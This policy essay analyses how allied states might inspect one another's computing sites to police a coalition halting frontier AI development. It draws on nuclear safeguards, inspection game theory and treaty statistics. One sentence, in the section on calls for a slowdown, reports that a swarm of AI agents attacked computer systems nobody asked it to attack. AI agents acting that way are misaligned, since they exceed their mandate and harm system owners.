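# Mutual inspection among allies as a model for policing an AI halt coalition

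## What members of a halt coalition would need to check, and who could do the checking

A halt coalition is a group of states that agree not to develop artificial intelligence (AI) beyond a set limit, before or without a worldwide agreement. Allies would start with some trust in one another, but relying on trust alone would leave each of them exposed, because a member that secretly continued could end up as the only one with a technology the others had given up. Mutual inspection is one proposed remedy. Members would open their computing sites to inspectors from the other members, or from a body that they run together. Western European states have admitted common inspectors to their civil nuclear plants since around 1960, and Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's since the early 1990s, but nobody has tried mutual inspection for an AI halt. It is unclear whether allies would agree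 to inspection more readily than rivals do, whether they would then inspect less strictly, and how much sovereignty each would have to give up.

### Why inspectors would look at computers

Developers produce an AI model in a training run, a long computation that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs fit a huge body of text and other data. For a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, the computation is too big for a single chip. Developers split it across tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which sit in data centres and constantly exchange intermediate results. "Compute" can mean either this hardware or the amount of calculation it performs, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers.

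The research group Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it knew of in mid-2026, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit, can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the arithmetic usual for training, and developers get perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. A run of Grok 4's size would therefore need roughly 14.5 million chip-days, which is about five months on 100,000 chips or nearly eight years on 5,000.

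Waiting eight years for a training run to finish makes no commercial sense. Epoch AI estimates that the longest worthwhile run is about nine months, so developers who want much more computation have to add chips, at one site or across several. A state cheating on a halt might be more patient than a company, but eight years is a very long time in this field.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives five reasons to build verification around compute. Frontier models require it. Large clusters of chips are physical objects that outsiders can detect. Governments can withhold chips more easily than data and algorithms, which are easy to copy. Inspectors can count chips and measure what they do. Chip production is also concentrated in a few firms, with TSMC of Taiwan making about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, so a verification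 system needs the consent of fewer parties.

Compute limits are weakened by their assumption that developers need large amounts of compute. Better algorithms reduce the amount a given ability requires, so a limit written in FLOP becomes looser every year unless members keep lowering it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list this among the core difficulties of such agreements. They also treat the size of a training run as a proxy for danger, chosen partly because AI safety science offers nothing better to measure. They expect that agreements may eventually have to cover further training of finished models and even their everyday use.

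For now, though, the largest AI data centers are hard to hide. Epoch AI tracks them through satellite images and permits in a public database, *AI data centers*. It estimates that the American site Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, draws about 1.1 gigawatts and cost some $35 billion. It projected that a larger site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, would reach about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026. The method also works abroad. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to estimate that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI equipment and about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

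If a small research group can do this, governments can presumably do better with their own satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing, which diplomats call national technical means. A state can use these to observe other states without their permission. But a picture of a building's roof and cooling equipment gives only a rough idea of how many chips are inside, and almost no idea of what they are computing.

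### Declared sites and undeclared ones

Inspectors would need to check whether the operators of a state's declared data centres, those it has reported to inspectors, use them as they say they do. Inspectors would also need to check separately whether the state has any undeclared data centres.

A halt would leave most computing legal. Members would still want to run existing models, forecast the weather and design drugs, often on the same chips that could train a forbidden model. This creates a risk of what nuclear inspectors call diversion, the movement of a declared resource to a forbidden use. Compute could be diverted so quickly that an operator could comply for eleven months of the year and still break the halt in the last one. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23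 runs a month of the size that produced GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. By the arithmetic above, 700,000 H100s could repeat the Grok 4 run in three weeks.

Someone has to monitor continuously how the chips are used, because counting them is not enough. In the approach Scher and Thiergart describe, the operator keeps a record of what every chip has been doing, and inspectors check parts of it, for instance by rerunning a sample of the declared jobs on a computer that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. They rate this as difficult against a determined state, partly because few computers exist that both sides would trust.

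None of that helps with a site inspectors don't know about. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret buildings, because the supply chain for advanced chips is narrow enough to monitor. Inspectors could start from the factories or from each state's declaration, visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Chips that left the factory but could not be located would be the warning sign.

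The main reason for this preference is distributed training, in which several data centres work on one model together. A single 5,000-chip site would need almost eight years for a run of Grok 4's size. Twenty such sites would need five months if the links between them were good enough to waste little time, and none would stand out from orbit as Colossus 2 does. Under a halt, any forbidden run would probably take this form, because a cheater would avoid using a conspicuous site. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

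Inspectors would also need to visit companies that rent out computing power, because much of the world's AI compute lies outside the leading laboratories. OpenAI has a great deal of compute, about 1.7 million H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's conversion of the data-centre power OpenAI has disclosed. But the parent companies of Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory own roughly a third of the world total, and the two laboratories probably use less than half of that. The rest serves cloud customers and the companies' other businesses.

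Checking declared use and finding undeclared sites require different evidence, so a coalition could do one well and the other very badly. Checking declared use requires people or instruments inside the building. Finding undeclared sites requires sales records, satellites, intercepted messages and people willing to talk. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for many kinds of claim.

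### Three kinds of inspector

In peer inspection, one member state checks sites in another using inspectors who work for and report to their home government. A joint inspectorate is a body created by the members together, and its inspectors answer to it rather than to their home governments. An outside inspectorate also answers to states that do not belong to the coalition.

The model for an outside inspectorate is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the worldwide body that checks nuclear safeguards, which are the accounting, measurements, seals, cameras and inspections that show that nobody has diverted nuclear material. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, is a joint inspectorate whose inspectors work for the European Commission. The Argentine–Brazilian agency ABACC is also a joint body, but it has an element of peer inspection because it sends Argentine nationals to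 inspect Brazilian plants and Brazilians to inspect Argentine ones. The IAEA inspects in both places as well, so neither arrangement shows how allies behave without outside inspection. Critics use the term "self-inspection" when a group of allies certifies its own compliance without any outside check.

The Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, often comes up in discussions of mutual inspection among allies. Its members share intelligence, which might help a halt coalition find undeclared sites, but the partnership has no inspectors.

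Finding an inspector whom all parties trust is a separate problem. Where they cannot find one, the UN Scientific Advisory Board considers monitoring devices built into the chips especially attractive. Expert estimates of when such devices could be ready for use between states range from two years, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars, to never. Allies may be able to do without them for longer than rivals could, because allies can consider one another as inspectors. This is the most obvious advantage of a coalition of allies, but it helps only if they inspect one another properly.

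### What a state gives up

Politicians who object to inspection tend to say that it cedes sovereignty. Ceding sovereignty can mean any of four concessions, and a government can make some of them and refuse others.

1. Letting inspectors in. Foreign or joint officials enter sites on the state's territory, most of which private companies own and some of which may do military work. The bargaining is over how often, at what notice and into which rooms. Physical inspection needs little new technology, so of all the methods it is the one that a coalition could start soonest.

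2. Revealing secrets. A visitor to a data centre might learn how a company trains its models, who its customers are or what the armed forces are computing. The UN board warns that even basic facts such as a site's location or capacity can give away something of strategic value. Entry and disclosure can come apart. An inspector who reads a sealed power meter has entered the building and learned little, while a state that hands over its computing records has revealed a lot without admitting anybody.

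3. Letting others judge compliance. Records have gaps and chips break, so someone has to decide whether a discrepancy is a clerical error or a violation. A state may admit inspectors and show them everything while still insisting that their findings are only advice.

4. Accepting penalties. A finding of violation has no consequences unless the members have agreed on some. For AI the natural penalty is to cut off the supply of chips, and some governments already do this to rivals through export controls. It would fall unevenly. A member that imports all its chips is easy to punish, and it was so before it joined. The United States, whose companies design most of them, is not.

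Members' main concern depends on who inspects. Under peer inspection, it is protecting secrets, because the inspectors report to a foreign government whose own companies may compete with the one under inspection. A joint inspectorate eases that concern but makes members more worried about judgement, because a common body decides who has cheated. Adding an outside inspectorate means also admitting inspectors and accepting verdicts from states that members may not regard as friends at all. Sharing intelligence on the Five Eyes pattern requires no member to admit inspectors or accept a verdict, which may be why governments find it comfortable.

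### Calls for a slowdown, and the missing coalition

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that has since gathered 1,386 signatures. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning the use of AI to do AI research. They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the means of slowing down together do not yet exist. They did not promise to use the tools if they were developed.

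In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that a swarm of AI agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack. The plan has three steps: outside evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's, then common standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, with government help, and finally an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. The second step comes closest to a coalition of friendly states, but it concerns pacing, which Amodei distinguishes from halting. The evaluators also fit none of the three kinds of inspector, because they check a company rather than a state, and a foreign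 government would have to take their word for what they found. According to Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea but did not help fill in the details. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei was calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

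As of December 2026, no halt coalition exists, and no major government has proposed to lead one. In September, President Donald Trump said that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and should not work with China on AI (Al Jazeera, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Days later, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Washington and Beijing have also set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Governments have formed AI groups for other purposes. In July, 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, signed an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China presents as a body for cooperation and governance (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026).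 In October, the United States and 16 other countries endorsed a plan to speed up science with AI (IANS, *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push*, 2026). In November, nine governments, including the United States, agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China (EconoTimes, *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*). A halt coalition might draw on similar members, but the purpose of this group is to guard a lead. All the evidence on how allies would police a halt is therefore indirect, and comes from theory, treaties on other subjects, uranium inspections and engineering work on chips.

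## What theory predicts about inspecting friends and inspecting rivals

Most theory about inspection comes from the Cold War. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) dates the first mathematical models to 1962 and 1963, when Melvin Dresher and Harold Kuhn sought ways to monitor arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. Later models still mostly describe two parties with opposed interests, so some of their assumptions may not hold for allies. Friends should generally find it easier to let each other's inspectors in. It is less clear that the inspections would deter violations, because the models assume that an inspector who finds a violation will act on it, and an ally might not.

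### Why rivals rarely admit inspectors

Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, Coe and Vaynman (2019) note in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Two rivals could often keep the same balance of power for much less if both agreed to build fewer weapons, yet they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete, because a state can prove its honesty by letting its rival inspect it, and with enough access neither side needs to trust the other. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, similarly proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes for AI in place of trust.

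The real obstacle, according to Coe and Vaynman, is that inspectors see too much. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. They call this the transparency–security trade-off and build a model around it. One state could arm in secret, and the other could respond by attacking or by arming too. In a deal, the state that could arm promises not to and gets better terms in return, which it loses if the other side catches it. It keeps its promise if

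δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here τ is the chance that monitoring catches an arms programme in progress, and λ is the chance that the programme succeeds in a given period. S is the value that the deal creates by sparing both sides a war or an arms race, which is also the most that a cheater can forfeit. W is what the state can expect once it has the new weapons, V is what it can expect under punishment, k is the cost of the programme and δ is the weight it puts on the next period. The left side is the expected loss from cheating and the right side the expected gain. (A programme that succeeds becomes obvious to everyone, which is why λ appears on the left as well.)

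This sets a minimum for τ. Inspection has to be more intrusive where a cheater could succeed quickly or would gain a lot, and both are plausible for AI. There is also a maximum, because the more the inspectors see, the better their government would do in a conflict, and at some point it would rather break the deal and use what it has learned. A deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results hold when both states may arm. That is closer to a halt coalition, whose members would all inspect and be inspected.

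Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit battleships but not aircraft. Battleships took years to build in open yards, so spies and newspapers could monitor construction. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military work, and nobody could check them without going inside. AI data centres are as conspicuous as battleships, but their computations are as hard to judge from outside as an aircraft factory's plans.

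Rivals do sometimes agree on inspections. In the early 1980s the United States proposed almost unlimited inspection of missile sites, then concluded that it could not accept such inspection itself. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to abolish their land-based intermediate-range missiles only after American officials devised narrower inspections. These included a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

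### What changes between friends

If two states do not expect to fight, knowing each other's weaknesses has no military value, so the upper limit on inspection disappears. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal is then always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, and that inspections never have to be perfect. To see why, suppose inspectors notice any cheating at once. A cheater then gains nothing it could not have had without a deal, and the other side is no worse off than without one, while keeping the deal saves both the cost of competing.

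Theory predicts that inspection will be safer where civilian companies run the sites, few other secrets are nearby and a free press already reports on the country's affairs. Commercial data centres in democracies mostly fit this description, except those that also serve the armed forces.

Inspection by a friend can still be risky, because a state may have good reason to hide weakness from a partner that relies on it. Coe and Vaynman's own interwar evidence includes an example. Britain had guaranteed France against a German attack under the Treaty of Locarno, but in the early 1930s its admirals knew that their stocks of war material were dangerously low. The minister in charge of the navy spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain resisted inspection partly because the French might have concluded from it that the guarantee was worthless.

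Commercial secrets are probably the bigger problem for a halt coalition. Coe and Vaynman count arms races as well as wars as conflict in their model, and the equivalent among allies would be a race between their AI industries. A government whose inspectors had learned how another member's best company trains its models could leave the halt with a head start, and the other member would know this when deciding how much to show. The upper limit on inspection therefore returns, at a level that depends on what the inspectors learn about the technology.

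Inspectors could learn a great deal. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors who work alongside staff at laboratories and data centres, question them, and have physical access to hardware and research projects. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong wants scientists to develop independent checks that expose neither trade secrets nor model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

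Outsiders might also steal what the inspectors know. A monitor that reports only whether a state is complying would in principle remove the trade-off, but Coe and Vaynman warn that a state may doubt the monitor's impartiality or fear that an adversary has infiltrated it. The United States reportedly infiltrated the UN inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s. Even in a coalition of friends, each additional inspectorate gives hostile outsiders another target.

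### Why inspectors act at random

Inspectors cannot be everywhere, so they have to decide where to go and how often. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the mathematics of this choice, which has spread from disarmament to auditing and pollution control. A ticket check is the simplest example.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) models fare dodging in Munich. If inspectors never came, passengers who cared only about money would not pay, and it would then be worth checking everyone. But if inspectors checked everyone, everyone would pay, and checking would waste money. Either side loses out if it is predictable, so the only stable outcome is for both to act at random. Inspectors should check each passenger with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine, which makes dodging cost as much on average as buying a ticket. With a fare of €3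 and a fine of €60, that means checking one passenger in twenty, and doubling the fine would cut it to one in forty. A heavier fine also reduces dodging, because the share of dodgers settles at the cost of a check divided by the fine.

Munich's real inspectors did worse. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that the fines covered only about half of what the inspectors cost. Avenhaus thinks one reason was that habitual dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time.

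In his version for arms control, a state gains by cheating undetected and suffers a sanction if inspectors catch it. It stays honest if the chance of detection is greater than the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the sanction. That chance must exceed 50 per cent if the sanction equals the gain, but only 10 per cent if the sanction is nine times as large. Harsh penalties can therefore replace frequent inspections, and a coalition that dislikes punishing its members has to inspect them more.

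Visits deter cheating less well if the inspected state can count them, a case von Stengel (2014) analyses in *Recursive Inspection Games*. Suppose an inspector has one visit in twelve months, and the penalty for being caught cheating is as large as the prize for getting away with it. By his formula, the inspector should visit in the first month with probability 1 in 13, in the second with probability 1 in 12 if the visit is still unused, and so on. Because the state can cheat safely for the rest of the year after the visit, it can expect about 85 per cent of the prize on average, and still half if the penalty is ten times the prize. Committing publicly to the random schedule helps, because the state then complies while a visit remains, but it still cheats afterwards. Since a forbidden training run might take only weeks, a few visits a year would be close to useless, whereas continuous monitoring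 never runs out.

Inspectors also raise false alarms. In Avenhaus's model, they can miss fewer violations only by accepting more false alarms, which harm both sides. An inspector who dreads embarrassing an ally would presumably demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, and so would miss more cheating. Avenhaus finds that the inspected state has a reason to stay honest if the inspector announces a strict enough standard beforehand and the state believes the announcement. This is a reason to settle the standard of proof when the treaty is signed, before anyone knows which states it will embarrass.

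One assumption in these models looks doubtful for allies. Avenhaus assumes that the inspector would rather have a violation exposed than hidden, which is reasonable for Washington and Moscow. An ally might prefer that the violation stay hidden, because that at least leaves the alliance intact. An inspector with that preference has little reason to look hard and no reason to report what it finds.

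### A condition for deterrence

A simple condition can include the step from finding a violation to acting on it. It is only an illustration, and the numbers that follow are invented. Inspection deters cheating at a site if

q × d × r × L > G

where q is the chance that inspectors check the site, d the chance that they then find the cheating, r the chance that somebody reports the finding and acts on it, L the resulting loss to the cheater, and G the gain from cheating. If L includes the prize that the cheater forfeits, this is Avenhaus's condition with the chance of detection split into parts and the chance of a response added.

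| | q | d | r | L | Expected loss | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 10 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Friends | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 6 | about 1.3 | 1.5 |

The rivals find only 20 per cent of the cheating but nearly always respond, so a cheater expects to lose more than it gains. The friends find 72 per cent but fail to deter cheating because they usually do not respond, and they punish less when they do. To deter it, they would have to raise their chance of responding, r, from 0.3 to above about 0.35. They could also keep r at 0.3 and either detect more than 83 per cent of the cheating or raise the penalty, L, from 6 to 10. If r falls to 0.25 while L is 6, even perfect detection is not enough.

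Rivals have less margin than the table suggests, because they need an r above 0.75. NIPP (2026), an occasional paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to call out and act on its opponents' violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. If so, the rivals' r of 0.9 is too high, and at 0.7 they fail as well.

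The comparison also depends on how tempting it is to cheat. If G doubles to 3, the rivals cannot deter cheating even if they punish every violation they find, because they find too few. The friends can still deter it if they punish about 70 per cent of the violations they find. For a halt on AI, where the gain from secretly continuing might be very large, the access that friends allow each other could be indispensable.

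### Would friends act on what they found?

The managerial school, a group of lawyers and political scientists whose leading members were Abram and Antonia Handler Chayes, offers the best list of reasons for not punishing a treaty partner. They held that states break treaties mostly because the text is ambiguous, they lack the means to comply or circumstances have changed, and that consultation works better than punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, set out the school's case in order to criticise it.

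On the managerial view, a government considering whether to punish a violator has to remember that it may need the violator's support later. This matters more between allies than between most states, because exposing an ally's secret AI programme could damage military cooperation that both governments value more than the halt. Retaliation can also hurt states that have done nothing wrong. If everyone in the coalition responds to cheating by resuming AI development, the honest members suffer the outcome they joined to prevent.

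Allies deal with each other for decades and on many subjects, so a cheat has more to lose and the others can choose from many smaller penalties. This makes deeper promises possible, but only up to a point, which Downs and colleagues calculate in an example about trade. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them, and if one cheats, the other suspends the deal for a time. A 5 per cent cut holds up if the suspension lasts two periods. Bigger cuts need longer suspensions because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal. Even the threat of permanent suspension cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

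Some allies are almost immune to punishment because the others depend on them. The managerial school observed that sanctions work best against weak countries and that only major powers can impose them alone. The United States would be the member its partners most needed to watch, but they could not easily cut it off from chips, so its L might be far below 6.

Penalties that are easy to impose would help. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and ships discharged between three and thirty times the limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which port officials could check, and allowed ports to detain ships without the right certificate. A day in detention cost an operator about $20,000. Compliance became almost perfect, and no government had to start a quarrel with another to enforce the rules. A coalition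 might partly achieve the same result by requiring a certificate for each data centre and having chip suppliers refuse deliveries without one, though a cheater would keep the chips it already had.

Peer inspectors may also exchange favours, because each government knows that its own sites will be inspected next and that a lenient report may earn one in return. Downs and colleagues describe a similar temptation in trade agreements, where political leaders want penalties heavy enough to prevent constant cheating but light enough that they can still cheat when an important lobby demands it.

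The most commonly proposed remedy is to take the decision away from the governments concerned. Under the old world trade rules, either party to a dispute could veto the verdict, and states imposed authorised sanctions only once. Since the World Trade Organization (WTO) took over in 1995, a panel's report has taken effect unless every member votes to reject it, and permission to retaliate has been similarly automatic. Most of these states were on friendly terms, and they accepted stricter enforcement when they made deeper commitments. An AI coalition could copy this approach by sending every finding to all members at once, or by obliging inspectors to report infringements, as Euratom does. But a determined member can still obstruct an automatic procedure, as the United States did by blocking new appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which lost its quorum in 2019 as a result.

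A last argument for friendly inspection is that better information may deter cheating by itself. A state that expects to be discovered also expects its partners to resume their own programmes before it has gained much, so it has less reason to cheat even if nobody imposes sanctions. This is plausible, but it still depends on the partners acting. The Washington Naval Treaty is a discouraging precedent. Its five signatories had fought on the same side in the First World War, yet Downs and colleagues report that a Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20 per cent. The historian they rely on, Robert Kaufman, concluded that the United States missed most of Japan's violations and that domestic politics kept it from responding to those it knew about or suspected. His conclusion is in tension with Coe and Vaynman's view that spies could monitor warships well enough,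 although they concede that small excesses would escape notice.

### High compliance with shallow promises

States comply with most of their treaties, but this doesn't show that friendly states would comply with an AI halt, because those treaties may have been easier to comply with. Downs and colleagues illustrate the problem with a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. She finds that an orchestra whose rehearsals have been cut by three-quarters makes no more mistakes than a well-funded one, and she concludes that rehearsals are useless, not realizing that the orchestra has switched to easier music.

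Governments avoid treaties they expect to fail to comply with, so a treaty's compliance record should be judged against its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. Many treaties with good records were shallow. The American–Soviet interim agreement of 1972 froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing number. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals credited to the Montreal Protocol came before the treaty was ratified. By contrast, in trade and European integration, where commitments deepened over time, enforcement also became stronger.

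An AI halt would be a very deep commitment for any country with a leading AI company, and a shallow one for a country without the chips to break it. The good record of allies under ordinary treaties is weak evidence of how countries with leading AI companies would behave. A coalition could also achieve excellent compliance by setting a generous limit. If it banned only training runs ten times larger than any so far, and training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the ban would not stop any training run for about seventeen months, and inspectors would report no violations during that time.

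A coalition of friends might be able to demand more of its members than a worldwide agreement could. Downs and colleagues suggest limiting membership to states that will rarely need to cheat, so that the members can set and enforce stricter rules. They say they do not know whether this is worth losing the states left outside.

### What the models cannot settle

These models cannot settle how much inspection is enough, because their results depend on payoffs that nobody can measure directly. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. If that is right, G is smaller than most people assume, and modest inspection might be enough. Someone who believes that the first country to build a far more capable AI will dominate the rest would choose a huge G and conclude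 that almost any inspection regime would fail.

Multiplying q, d and r also assumes they are independent, which they probably are not. Inspectors who expect their superiors to bury a report will look less carefully, so a low r would reduce d. For an undeclared site, q is close to zero, and the friends' advantage in access disappears. The models treat each state as a single decision-maker, but a company might cheat without its government's knowledge, and that government might welcome the inspectors' help.

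Allies can also fall out before a halt ends. According to the New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), leadership changes and unrest can open the way to arms control between adversaries. The same events could turn an ally into a less friendly state, which would keep whatever its inspectors had already learned.

Modellers assume that a state might break a treaty it has ratified, which officials sometimes complain is insulting. Avenhaus answers that nobody can show that honesty is a state's best choice without working out what it would gain by cheating. Making this assumption is not evidence that allies would cheat on a halt. Theory also cannot determine whether r among friends is nearer to 0.3 or 0.9. That depends on how governments have treated their friends in practice, and the available statistics suggest some leniency.

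## What treaty and peer-review statistics show about leniency among friends

There seem to be no statistics on how strictly allies inspect one another, but researchers have studied two related kinds of record. They have counted clauses in arms control treaties, which set out who may inspect whom. They have also measured whether governments are more lenient toward their friends in peer reviews, where they comment on each other's policies.

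### Who inspects under arms control treaties

The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, maintains a database of 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021. It calculates that 40 per cent of the weapons these agreements regulate have no oversight. The verification section of the database covers only about a quarter of the agreements. It lists 99 arrangements for checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015.

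After a two-day research workshop in April 2026, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, sorted the 99 arrangements by inspector. Bilateral treaties use peer inspectors 95 per cent of the time. Multilateral treaties use institutional inspectors 47.4 per cent of the time. These work either for a body that the treaty created or for an existing one such as the IAEA, so the category mixes joint and outside inspectorates. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, used the same data, and their figures imply this breakdown:

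| Type of treaty | Peer inspectors | Institutional inspectors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral | 58 | 3 | 61 |
| Multilateral | 20 | 18 | 38 |
| All | 78 | 21 | 99 |

The percentages are shares of arrangements, not treaties, so a treaty with many kinds of inspection weighs more than one with a single kind. (Chennery and colleagues also count 31 treaties instead of 33.) Even among multilateral treaties, peer inspection is slightly more common.

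Institutional inspectors use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as peer inspectors do. A permanent organisation can run equipment all year, and an AI halt would need that kind of continuous monitoring. The ratio is based on only 21 institutional arrangements, though, and peer inspectors can also watch continuously if their governments pay for it. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

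Institutions also handle most challenge inspections, which take place when one state suspects another of cheating. Of the 13 in the data, institutions handle nine and peer inspectors handle four, even though 78 arrangements use peer inspectors and only 21 use institutions. Chennery and colleagues conclude that an institution's credibility matters most in adversarial cases.

### Two members or ten

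Larger groups turn to institutions partly because the number of pairings needed for mutual inspection grows faster than the membership. If every member of a coalition inspects every other, n members need n(n − 1) pairings of an inspecting state with an inspected one. Two members need two pairings, five need 20 and ten need 90, whereas a joint inspectorate for ten members deals with only ten states.

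Suppose that each of ten members has five large data centres, and that every government wants to visit every foreign centre once a year. The coalition then needs 450 visits a year, nine to each site. A joint inspectorate could visit every site once with 50 visits, and could use the other 400 for repeat visits at random.

The problem may be smaller for AI than these numbers suggest, because a few countries own most of the chips. If only three of the ten members had data centres large enough to matter, 27 pairings would cover them.

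Members could also share inspections by rota. If two other members inspected each state, a coalition of ten would need 20 pairings, which it could arrange so that no two states inspected each other. This would remove the most direct opportunity for trading favours. But the seven members not involved in a given inspection would have to rely on the findings of the two that carried it out.

Argentina and Brazil set up a joint body even though two countries have only each other to inspect, so convenience cannot be the only reason to have one. Another reason, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, is that states find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as politically motivated.

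### What a count of clauses leaves out

Counting the inspection clauses in treaties does not show whether inspectors used their rights, what they found or whether anyone responded. Some clauses never bind the states that signed them. According to the Alva Myrdal Centre, the United States signed the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapon sales between countries, but never ratified it, and President Trump announced in 2019 that the country would withdraw. Other clauses are in force but go unused. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that states have tended not to demand a challenge inspection when a great power backs the suspect. They therefore want unusual computing activity to trigger inspections automatically under an AI treaty, so that no state has to make the accusation.

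The counts are also weak evidence about how friends inspect each other. Many of the bilateral treaties were between Washington and Moscow, so the 95 per cent figure largely reflects inspection between rivals.

Rivals also agreed to the toughest verification rules. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored the verification provisions of 31 agreements from 0 to 100, giving most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access. The top three were all American treaties with the Soviet Union or Russia: START I (58.7), New START (56.8) and the intermediate-range missile treaty (53.7). The Biological Weapons Convention, a multilateral treaty whose members never agreed on a verification protocol, scored 18.8. The exact scores depend on weights the team chose, and they measure the rules, not the results. For example, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran came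 fourth with 48.8, but the United States withdrew from it.

Wan and colleagues think the American–Soviet treaties scored well because both sides were equally motivated and able to demand strict verification from each other. A halt coalition would probably lack that symmetry, since a member with no advanced data centres has nothing to offer in return for access to American ones. Friends have rarely had a reason to limit each other's weapons, so there are few treaties that could show whether they would write weaker rules than rivals do.

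### How states judge their friends on human rights

Peer reviews offer better evidence on leniency, because the same governments judge friends and rivals under the same procedure. The most elaborate is the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN member states examine each other's human rights records every four or five years. Other states share 140 minutes to comment and make recommendations. The state under review must then say which recommendations it accepts.

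Terman and Voeten (2017), in *The relational politics of shame*, analysed 41,066 recommendations from the first 20 sessions and graded each from 1 to 3 for severity. States accepted 96 per cent of recommendations at level 1, which contain praise or a trivial request. They accepted 84 per cent at level 2, which covers general encouragement, and 56 per cent at level 3, where the critic asks the state to change its behaviour.

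Terman and Voeten measured friendship between two states by how similarly they vote in the UN General Assembly, and also by military alliances, arms sales and aid. They controlled for the subject of each recommendation, the difference between the two states' human rights records, and the fact that some states are harsher critics or more frequent targets than others.

The peer-review statistics show that states are slightly more lenient toward their friends. When two states' voting is one standard deviation closer, the average severity of their recommendations to each other falls by 0.13 points, equivalent to 13 in every 100 recommendations dropping by one level. After controlling for voting, a formal alliance reduces severity by only 0.04 points. Allies still made 1,454 recommendations of the harshest kind to one another.

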